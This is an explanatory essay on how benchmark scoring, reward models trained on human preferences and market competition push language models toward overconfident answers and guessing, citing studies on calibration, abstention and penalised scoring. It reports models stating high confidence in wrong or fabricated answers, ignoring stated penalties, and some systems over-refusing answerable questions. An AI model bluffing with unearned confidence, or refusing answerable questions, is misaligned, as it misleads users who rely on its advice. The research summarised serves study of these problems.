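# How incentives to appear confident, novel or efficient distort AI advice

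## What an AI adviser knows, what it shows and what people do with it

A decision-support system is software that recommends an option or an estimate to a person who makes the final decision. Some are old and narrow, like programs that mark suspicious patches on a mammogram for a radiologist or propose a credit limit to a loan officer. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The chatbot becomes a decision-support system whenever somebody asks it which mortgage to take or whether to see a doctor about a rash.

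AI advice gives people an impression of how far to trust it, and that impression can be wrong even when the advice is right. The companies that build these systems compete for test scores, users' approval, paying customers and advertisers, and any of these can favour answers that sound certain, look original or arrive so quickly that nobody checks them. Whether people make worse decisions as a result is a separate question and harder to answer.

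### Internal and expressed confidence

Internal confidence is an estimate, recovered from the system itself, of the probability that its answer is right. With a language model, the usual method is to read the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words. If a model answering a four-option question assigns 0.6 to "B", 0.6 is a first estimate of its confidence in that answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took such readings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on factual questions. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers used 1,000 separate questions to rescale them. The rescaled probabilities tracked the model's accuracy closely.

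Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty an output conveys through words, numbers or tone. "The answer is B" conveys high confidence because it leaves out any doubt, while "I'm 60% sure it's B" conveys less. Kumaran and colleagues also had each model rate its own answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the rescaled probabilities did, but they added information about when a model would decline to answer. Decoding the network's activity suggested that both measures capture only part of something richer, and that there is no single true number inside the model for an honest adviser to report.

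A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Hedges help only if they appear more often on claims that are less reliable. If a model hedges every answer equally, the hedges give no information about any particular answer, as Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

Abstaining, or declining to answer (for example, by saying "I don't know"), can leave users with fewer correct answers. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o questions that each had a right answer among the options, allowed it to abstain and told it to play safe. It declined 56.6% of the questions. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%, but the share of all questions it got right fell from 63.7% to 30.0%.

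The same researchers showed that a model's internal confidence causally affects whether it abstains. In Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they measured how the network's activity differed between confident and unconfident answers, then added or subtracted that difference while the model ran. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards doubt and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence. The push towards confidence made it more likely to answer without giving it any new knowledge, and accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

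### Calibration, and why it is not enough

An AI adviser is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that level of confidence. An adviser that attaches 90% confidence to each of 100 recommendations is calibrated at that level if 90 prove right, and overconfident by 15 percentage points if 75 do.

Overstating confidence by 15 percentage points can reverse a decision. Suppose a firm gains $1,000 when it acts on a right recommendation and loses $4,000 when it acts on a wrong one. Acting then pays only if the recommendation is more than 80% likely to be right. At the stated 90%, the firm would expect to gain $500 per decision (0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 4,000), but at the true 75% it loses $250 on average.

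A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its true probability. A common example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and the adviser reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The adviser above has an expected score of 0.21 when it reports 90%, and would lower it to 0.1875 by reporting 75%.

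An adviser can be fairly accurate and still badly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both right about 69% of the time, but Gemini's stated confidence typically differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 10 for Claude.

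Conversely, a system can be perfectly calibrated and still give confidence scores that don't help users tell good answers from bad ones. Yona and colleagues describe a system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Nobody can use the score because it is the same for every answer. Similarly, a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days are more likely to be wet.

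This system lacks discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, scores for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 must withhold 52% of its right answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. They conclude that such a model should mostly answer, and hedge where its internal confidence is low.

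### From an incentive to a decision

Reliance means acting on advice, as when a doctor prescribes the drug that software recommends. Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

Distortion is the difference between the decision a person makes and the one they would make if the same advice were presented honestly. The firm in the example acts at 90% and would have held back at 75%, so its decision is distorted. Another firm, for which acting is worthwhile above 60%, would go ahead in either case, so its decision is not distorted even though its adviser is just as overconfident. Overstatement can even help. A manager who subtracts 15 percentage points from any figure a computer displays will reach the correct 75% from the inflated 90%, but would reach 60% from the honest 75%.

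An incentive therefore affects a decision in two steps. It changes what the adviser shows, and that changes what a person decides. Each step needs its own evidence, and a person may take in what the adviser shows without changing their decision.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old by now. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with about 0.59 for the estimates of people who read the ordinary explanations. The researchers then added "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" to the explanations, and readers gave higher estimates when the wording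 was more confident. In the subset of cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers judged more accurately whether the answers were right.

Matched wording did not change participants' accuracy, though, when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Most participants were laypeople answering specialist exam questions, so they could learn when to doubt the model's answer and still not know a better one. Specialists might benefit more from the same hedges.

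The first link needs some care too, because "the incentive" can act in at least three places.

The incentive to appear confident can influence a company. Yona and colleagues argue that providers release models that answer nearly everything because they are often unwilling to lose the correct answers a model would withhold if it abstained more. This claim is about business decisions, so the way to test it is to examine what firms sell, advertise and measure.

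An incentive to appear confident can also act on a training process, where it may raise a model's confidence without anyone asking for that. Many assistants learn from a reward model, which imitates human preferences and scores the assistant's answers. If the people whose preferences it learned liked firm answers, firm answers score higher. The natural test is to compare the same model before and after this training. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that models leave their first phase of training with well-calibrated uncertainty and lose some of that calibration later. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites an account in which learning to imitate examples tends to leave confidence calibrated, while optimising for a reward pushes it up. Tests that mark answers only right or wrong, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticises for rewarding bluffs,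 can influence both the company and the training process.

An incentive can also affect the model's choice of words as it answers, through the instructions in the prompt. Experimenters can test this by changing only the instructions and keeping the model and questions the same. According to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), praise for caution or for confident brevity can shift the mix between hedged answers and confident errors. Explicit penalties seem to do less. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models they would score +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of varying size for a wrong answer. Models should abstain more as the penalty grows, but their abstention rate stayed nearly flat, according to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini responded far more to a reward for abstaining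 than to the penalty for errors. If this holds widely, a company that has trained a model to sound sure cannot rely on a warning in the prompt to undo that training.

### How overconfident language models are

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions that ranged from science trivia to law-school logic puzzles. They asked the models for the probability that each answer was right. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by nine points.

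The average combines opposite errors, because the models were mostly underconfident on the science questions and reading comprehension but overconfident on the logic puzzles. To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers built a test from US life tables in which the model guesses the age at which a person will die and gives the chance that the guess is within a given number of years of the truth. For a margin of one year, the average stated chance was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. For 20 years, they were 80.5% and 92.0%. Psychologists know this "hard-easy effect" from human judgement, and its simplest explanation involves no incentive. Confidence is a noisy signal that responds to difficulty less than accuracy does, so hard tests produce overconfidence and easy ones produce underconfidence. Michael and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, but overconfidence on a hard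 test is weak evidence that anyone rewarded the model for overstating its confidence.

On the life-table test, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were close to calibrated. Their confidence averaged 53.5% and they scored 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models scored 52.8%, but their confidence averaged 66.5%.

Forecasting gives a cleaner check because models can't have memorised the answers. In December 2025 Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five leading models 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, all about events that resolved after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest gap between average confidence (73.8%) and accuracy (69.3%). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the largest, at 81.7% and 65.7%. Nel's headline calibration errors are much larger, but they look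 unreliable because the prompt asked for confidence that the outcome would be "yes", and some models appear to have given their confidence in whichever answer they had picked. The averages are less vulnerable to that confusion.

Results for 2026 models are mixed. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while the confidence of Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite differed from its accuracy by about 34 points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) had models answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of at least 90%, averaging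 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were right, though it did much worse on the 20 answers it rated in the eighties. This was a small audit by an author who works at a company, and a later check found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, which makes models look more overconfident than they are.

Some models do not even state more confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36 for four families of open models, meaning the models tended to state more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found that, on the narrow task of guessing authors' ages, stated confidence in five of six frontier models was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

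The widest gap between forecast and result comes from a test in which the model still did better on the problems it rated higher. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Of the 100 it listed, 87 proved to be clearly stated and still open. Its forecasts for these averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. Because the model picked the problems itself, the list favoured ones whose difficulty it had underrated, so the gap is weak evidence about its confidence in everyday answers. The forecasts would still have helped a mathematician decide what to try first, since the model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more and five of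 the other 70.

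## How tests that score a wrong answer like a blank reward guessing

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed marking scheme. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors argue that this rule helps explain why models still hallucinate, that is, produce plausible falsehoods. Under this rule a guess can never lower a score and may raise it, so developers who work to raise scores will end up with models that guess.

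### From the marking rule to the habit

Kalai and his co-authors reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions across many subjects). On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and the rubric suggests that "I don't know" may earn less than a fair reply containing hallucinations. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found no reward for abstaining in four other widely used benchmarks.

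If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns none, a guess cannot lower the score. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so answering is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. A blind guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average. Letting the model search the web doesn't remove the problem, because the rule still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

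Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60, and on the other 40 a guess has a 10% chance of being right. The model that abstains on those 40 scores 60. On average, the model that guesses scores 64 and ranks higher, although it gives 36 wrong answers.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that developers optimise for these scores. Kalai and his co-authors base it on the prominence of leaderboards and a comparison with students who bluff in exams. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence about how companies decide what to train and release. Ravikumar distinguishes two ways a benchmark could matter. A developer may train a model on its questions, so that the marking rule directly changes the model. Or a company may train several versions and release the one that scores best, which would favour versions that guess even if no training run had rewarded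 guessing.

There is also evidence that developers can resist the pressure. Ravikumar concedes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all used honesty training to get their models to abstain more appropriately, even though the main benchmarks didn't change their marking. In 2024 results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o left 1.0% of the questions unattempted, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku left 75.3%. Both companies faced the same leaderboards, so the marking rule can't have determined how often their models guessed.

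There is better evidence for the last step, that models learn to guess from these rewards, because a common training method uses the same scoring rule as the benchmarks. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, which is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Ravikumar cites a comparison of two pairs of models in which training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Ravikumar also cites an experiment in which such training on school mathematics made a model more likely to try to use software tools it didn't have. Two pairs are a small sample, but the second result suggests that the habit of guessing can spread to tasks outside the training.

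Kalai and his co-authors trace the origin of the errors to pretraining rather than to test scores. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to imitate the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. The researchers prove that a model which does this well will produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, and shows that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A finished product can still avoid hallucination, for example by answering only from a database and otherwise replying "I don't know". The researchers offer the marking rule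 as the reason later training doesn't push models further toward admitting when they don't know.

### Making errors cost something

The proposed repair is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Kalai and his co-authors suggest choosing a confidence threshold *t*, then giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects this from answering:

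*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying the expected score for answering by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2) and 0.9 means 9. A threshold of 0 means no penalty, which is the ordinary scoring rule.

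If a wrong answer loses 4 points, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. In the test of 100 questions, the guesser still gets 64 right, but it loses 144 points for its 36 errors and finishes on −80. The abstainer still scores 60. The guesser falls behind because each of its 40 guesses at 10% confidence loses 3.5 points on average.

Some human exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers had also built separate hallucination tests with penalties before 2025. Kalai and his co-authors want the penalty in the mainstream benchmarks instead, because a model that does well on a specialist test but loses points on all the popular ones still looks worse overall. They also want each test to state its confidence threshold for answering. Without that information, a model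 has to use the same level of caution on every test, and no single level is best for every penalty.

Ravikumar shows how much the size of the penalty for a wrong answer matters by re-marking the published SimpleQA results of eight models from 2024. GPT-4o came second on plain accuracy, with 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, it drops to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which got only 5.1% right. With a penalty of 2 points, the top two places go to the two models that left about 75% of the questions unattempted. A program that answered nothing would have beaten all eight under either penalty. SimpleQA's questions are hard, and on a hard enough test a penalty mostly rewards leaving questions blank, so the scores are a poor guide to which model would be useful. Ravikumar proposes publishing each model's score under a range of penalties, so that readers can look up the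 result for the penalty that matches how serious a wrong answer would be for them.

### Telling a model about the penalty

Researchers have since tested whether models will abstain more when a prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. If models did this, a developer could discourage guessing without retraining them.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed the models to abstain and set the penalty for an error at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither figure changed much as the penalty rose.

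The models could often have done better by using their stated confidence to decide when to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, which found similarly flat abstention rates, also collected the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's choice to answer or abstain matched what its stated confidence implied only about 26% of the time. When the researchers replaced the model's choices by applying the threshold to its stated confidence, its average score, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. That is still below the zero it would have earned by answering nothing, because the stated confidence was too high. An instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

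According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, four frontier models in a 2026 version of the Kalai study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o instead abstained too often, declining 47% of questions when the instructions set a threshold of only 10%.

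*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also reports an experiment that separates models' willingness to abstain from their use of a stated confidence threshold. It tested 12 versions of four small open models on trivia questions. With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models barely used the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was right. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04.

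These findings don't refute the claim that tests teach models to guess, because that claim is about what training rewarded. A habit formed over thousands of rewarded guesses might well survive one sentence in a prompt, and Mohamadi and colleagues read their results that way. But the jump from 20% to 91% complicates that reading. It suggests that in small models the habit of answering is easy to override, and that these models can't reliably compare their confidence with a number. A model with that weakness would respond badly to stated penalties however its developers had scored its tests.

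Given these findings, adding a threshold to a benchmark would change the scores immediately but do little to change how today's models behave. Any benefit would have to come later, from developers training their models for the new scoring.

### Changing the reward in training

Mohamadi and colleagues tested that kind of training. They kept the standard method but gave the model 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. They trained separate copies of a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. Only the size of the penalty varied between copies, apart from small adjustments to the run without a penalty.

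With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. It had learned roughly which puzzles it could solve. During training with a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% and then fell back to about 10%, while the model kept abstaining on nearly all the hard ones. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything.

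The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. Without a penalty, it got 88.6% of the problems right and 11.4% wrong. Training with a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers by about five percentage points, to 6.25%, and right answers by only one, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 10 is better only for someone who loses at least three times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

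No single model scored best at every penalty. On the logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per puzzle when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 at the 20-point penalty. A company that sells one model to users with different tolerances for error would prefer a model that adjusts to the penalty stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the stated penalty, but it abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose and didn't match the results of the separately trained models.

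Training on stated thresholds can also produce behavior that fails when the threshold or prompt changes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a 7-billion-parameter open model trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold not used in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 90% when the experimenter also asked it to keep replies to a few words. A version trained at four thresholds did better at new ones, answering fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the request for short replies undid its caution too.

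Rewards in training can create or suppress guessing, at least in small models on questions with checkable answers. This makes the argument about benchmarks more credible, but it does not prove that benchmarks caused the guessing in commercial systems. To show that, one would want to compare a developer's models before and after it switched the tests it optimises for.

### What penalties change in products on sale

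Many businesses use retrieval products, which search a collection of documents and have a language model answer from what they find. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three of these products on 1,000 factual questions, three times each, and deducted 4 points for each wrong answer. They didn't tell the products about the penalty, so the results show how each one normally behaves. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three.

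Every product searched the same 1,000 documents. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions, so a product that relies only on its sources should decline to answer those. The researchers counted any answer to these questions as an error, even a correct one, because the model must have guessed or drawn it from its training.

| System | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average score with penalty | Replied when the documents had no answer |
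|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0.793 | 98.1% |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 0.862 | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.767 | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 55.4% | −1.933 | not applicable |

Google's product leads on accuracy and OpenAI's leads when points are deducted for errors, although the gap between their penalised scores fell just short of statistical significance in the researchers' test. The special rule for the 18 questions accounts for part of the change in ranking. Without it, OpenAI's product would still lead at a penalty of 4, by about 0.87 to 0.85, but Google's would stay ahead at a penalty of 1.

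CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often and still came last on both measures, so the penalty didn't simply favour the most cautious system. In pilot runs, about a third of its failures were refusals to answer when the software had already found the answer. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the other two products had been told to decline when the documents didn't support an answer. Eighteen questions are also too few to separate CustomGPT.ai's 16.7% from OpenAI's 22.2%, though Google's 98.1% is clearly different from both.

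The bottom row gives the most direct evidence that recent models still guess. With no documents to consult and step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 attempted 84% of the questions and got only 34% of those right.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, already penalizes wrong answers in its large AA-Omniscience benchmark. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets zero for abstaining. In the 2025 results that Ravikumar cites, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

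The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate" for the same test, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know, but it is easy to misread as the chance that a given answer is wrong. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 4. Its hallucination rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Another gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and abstains on 54, for a rate of 6 out of 60, or 10%. Yet only about 6% of the answers the first model gives are wrong, compared with 13% for the second.

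## Whether people mark down doubt, and how models learn from it

A benchmark needs an answer key, but much of the advice people ask for, such as how to write a business plan or handle a difficult boss, can't be marked simply right or wrong. For these requests, developers train assistants on people's judgements of which answers are better, and those people may also mark down answers that express honest doubt.

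According to one argument, AI assistants learn to sound sure because people dislike doubt in advice. On this account, the raters whom developers hire choose answers that sound sure, a reward model trained on those choices gives such answers higher scores, and the assistant is trained to earn high scores. The claim that people dislike doubt comes from research on human advisers, which supports it only in part.

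### How people judge confident advisers

In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to Wake Forest University's account of the work, people think a more confident adviser knows more and has been right more often, even when neither is true. Psychologists call this use of confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic.

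Competition makes advisers more overconfident. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), participants who sold advice to others were overconfident even when each had a single customer, and overconfidence helped them sell. They became more overconfident when they had to compete for customers. A press report on a similar experiment by Moore, copied on the blog Crossing Wall Street as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes how this happened. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was before choosing one, but not the advice itself. Confident advisers found more buyers, so advisers' answers became more and more precise over the rounds. Buyers started to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their attraction to confidence outweighed this.

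Confidence can also backfire. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that errors made confident witnesses lose more credibility than unconfident ones. In an experiment described by the British Psychological Society, participants read testimony from two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

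In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested when confidence helps an adviser and when it hurts. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. Some advisers stated about 95% confidence and others about 30%, and within each group some were always right and others always wrong. When participants learned after each guess whether the adviser had been right, they rated confident but wrong advisers the least credible. How far they moved towards the advice depended on its accuracy, with no significant effect of confidence. Without feedback, accuracy made no difference, and participants moved on average 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% towards an unconfident one's.

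Another group could buy feedback with one of the lottery tickets they earned for accurate guesses. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to check, and it also persuaded those who hadn't checked. Among participants who bought feedback, confident and unconfident advisers were equally persuasive, but people who choose to check may differ from the rest in other ways.

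A rater who compares two AI answers without looking anything up is much like the participants who got no feedback. If the comparison holds, raters will reward confidence less when they have the time and knowledge to check the answers.

### A confident manner and certain content

People mark down some kinds of doubt but not others. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but not to advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. When participants chose between advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

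These results separate an adviser's manner from the content of the advice. "There's a 60% chance of rain" has uncertain content but a confident manner, because the speaker sounds sure of the estimate. "I'm not sure, but it's going to rain" has a doubtful manner but definite content. People seem to penalise the doubtful manner, perhaps because it suggests incompetence. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports a related finding, that a claim of certainty is more believable when it describes the world than when it describes the speaker.

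The distinction doesn't always hold. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants disliked it when confident-sounding advisers added "probably", although that word describes the event just as a percentage does. Such words may give people too little information. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

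In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured whether people followed advice, rather than whether they liked the adviser. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sports, and could earn money for accuracy. They then saw an adviser's prediction, which in ten of the studies came from a statistical model. Some participants saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others were also told there was a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. Participants who saw the interval were about three percentage points more likely to choose the advice over their own prediction.

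The effect did not depend on the quality of the advice. In one study, researchers made good baseball predictions worse by adding or subtracting random amounts, and giving a range still increased their persuasiveness by about as much. An adviser can therefore gain credibility by giving a range, even if the advice is bad or the range was not worked out honestly.

Most of these studies asked for forecasts, which people know are uncertain. But an expert would know the answer to many of the questions people ask chatbots, and giving a probability there may look like ignorance. Consistent with this, Palmeira and Heath (2025) report in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but that reflective thinking made no difference when the situation was highly certain.

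### From raters' choices to reward scores

Training on human preferences usually starts with a model that already follows instructions. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model then learns to give each answer a score, *R*. The standard method assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))

and adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. Equal scores imply an even chance, and a lead of one point implies about 73%. Training an assistant on these scores is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

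Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined both a reward model and the choices behind it. They used an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, to score different ways of answering questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. Under the formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements implies that a rater would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time.

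Raters' real choices were much less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. The bias was against hedges rather than in favour of emphasis, so the easiest way for a model to score well is to leave out expressions of doubt.

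The reward model seems to have turned a mild tendency into a severe penalty. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers describe the scored responses as phrases such as "I think it's", which barely resemble the full answers in the training data.

It is also unclear whether raters disliked the hedges or the answers that contained them. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine language models in 2023, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. If the hedged answers in the preference data were also less accurate, raters who cared only about accuracy would have rejected them more often. To find out which they disliked, researchers would need to show raters the same answer with and without the hedge.

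Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models by adding a line stating a confidence between 0 and 10 to answers from a standard test set. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with a confidence of 7 to 10 than with one of 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. Preference datasets rarely contain such confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues note, so the reward models probably didn't learn this directly from raters. They may have extended a bias against verbal hedges to low numbers, or learned a general association between high numbers and quality.

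Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top model in a major reward-model ranking and the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects. A good reward model would rank direct right answers first, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers last. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Adding the hedge to right answers reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average.

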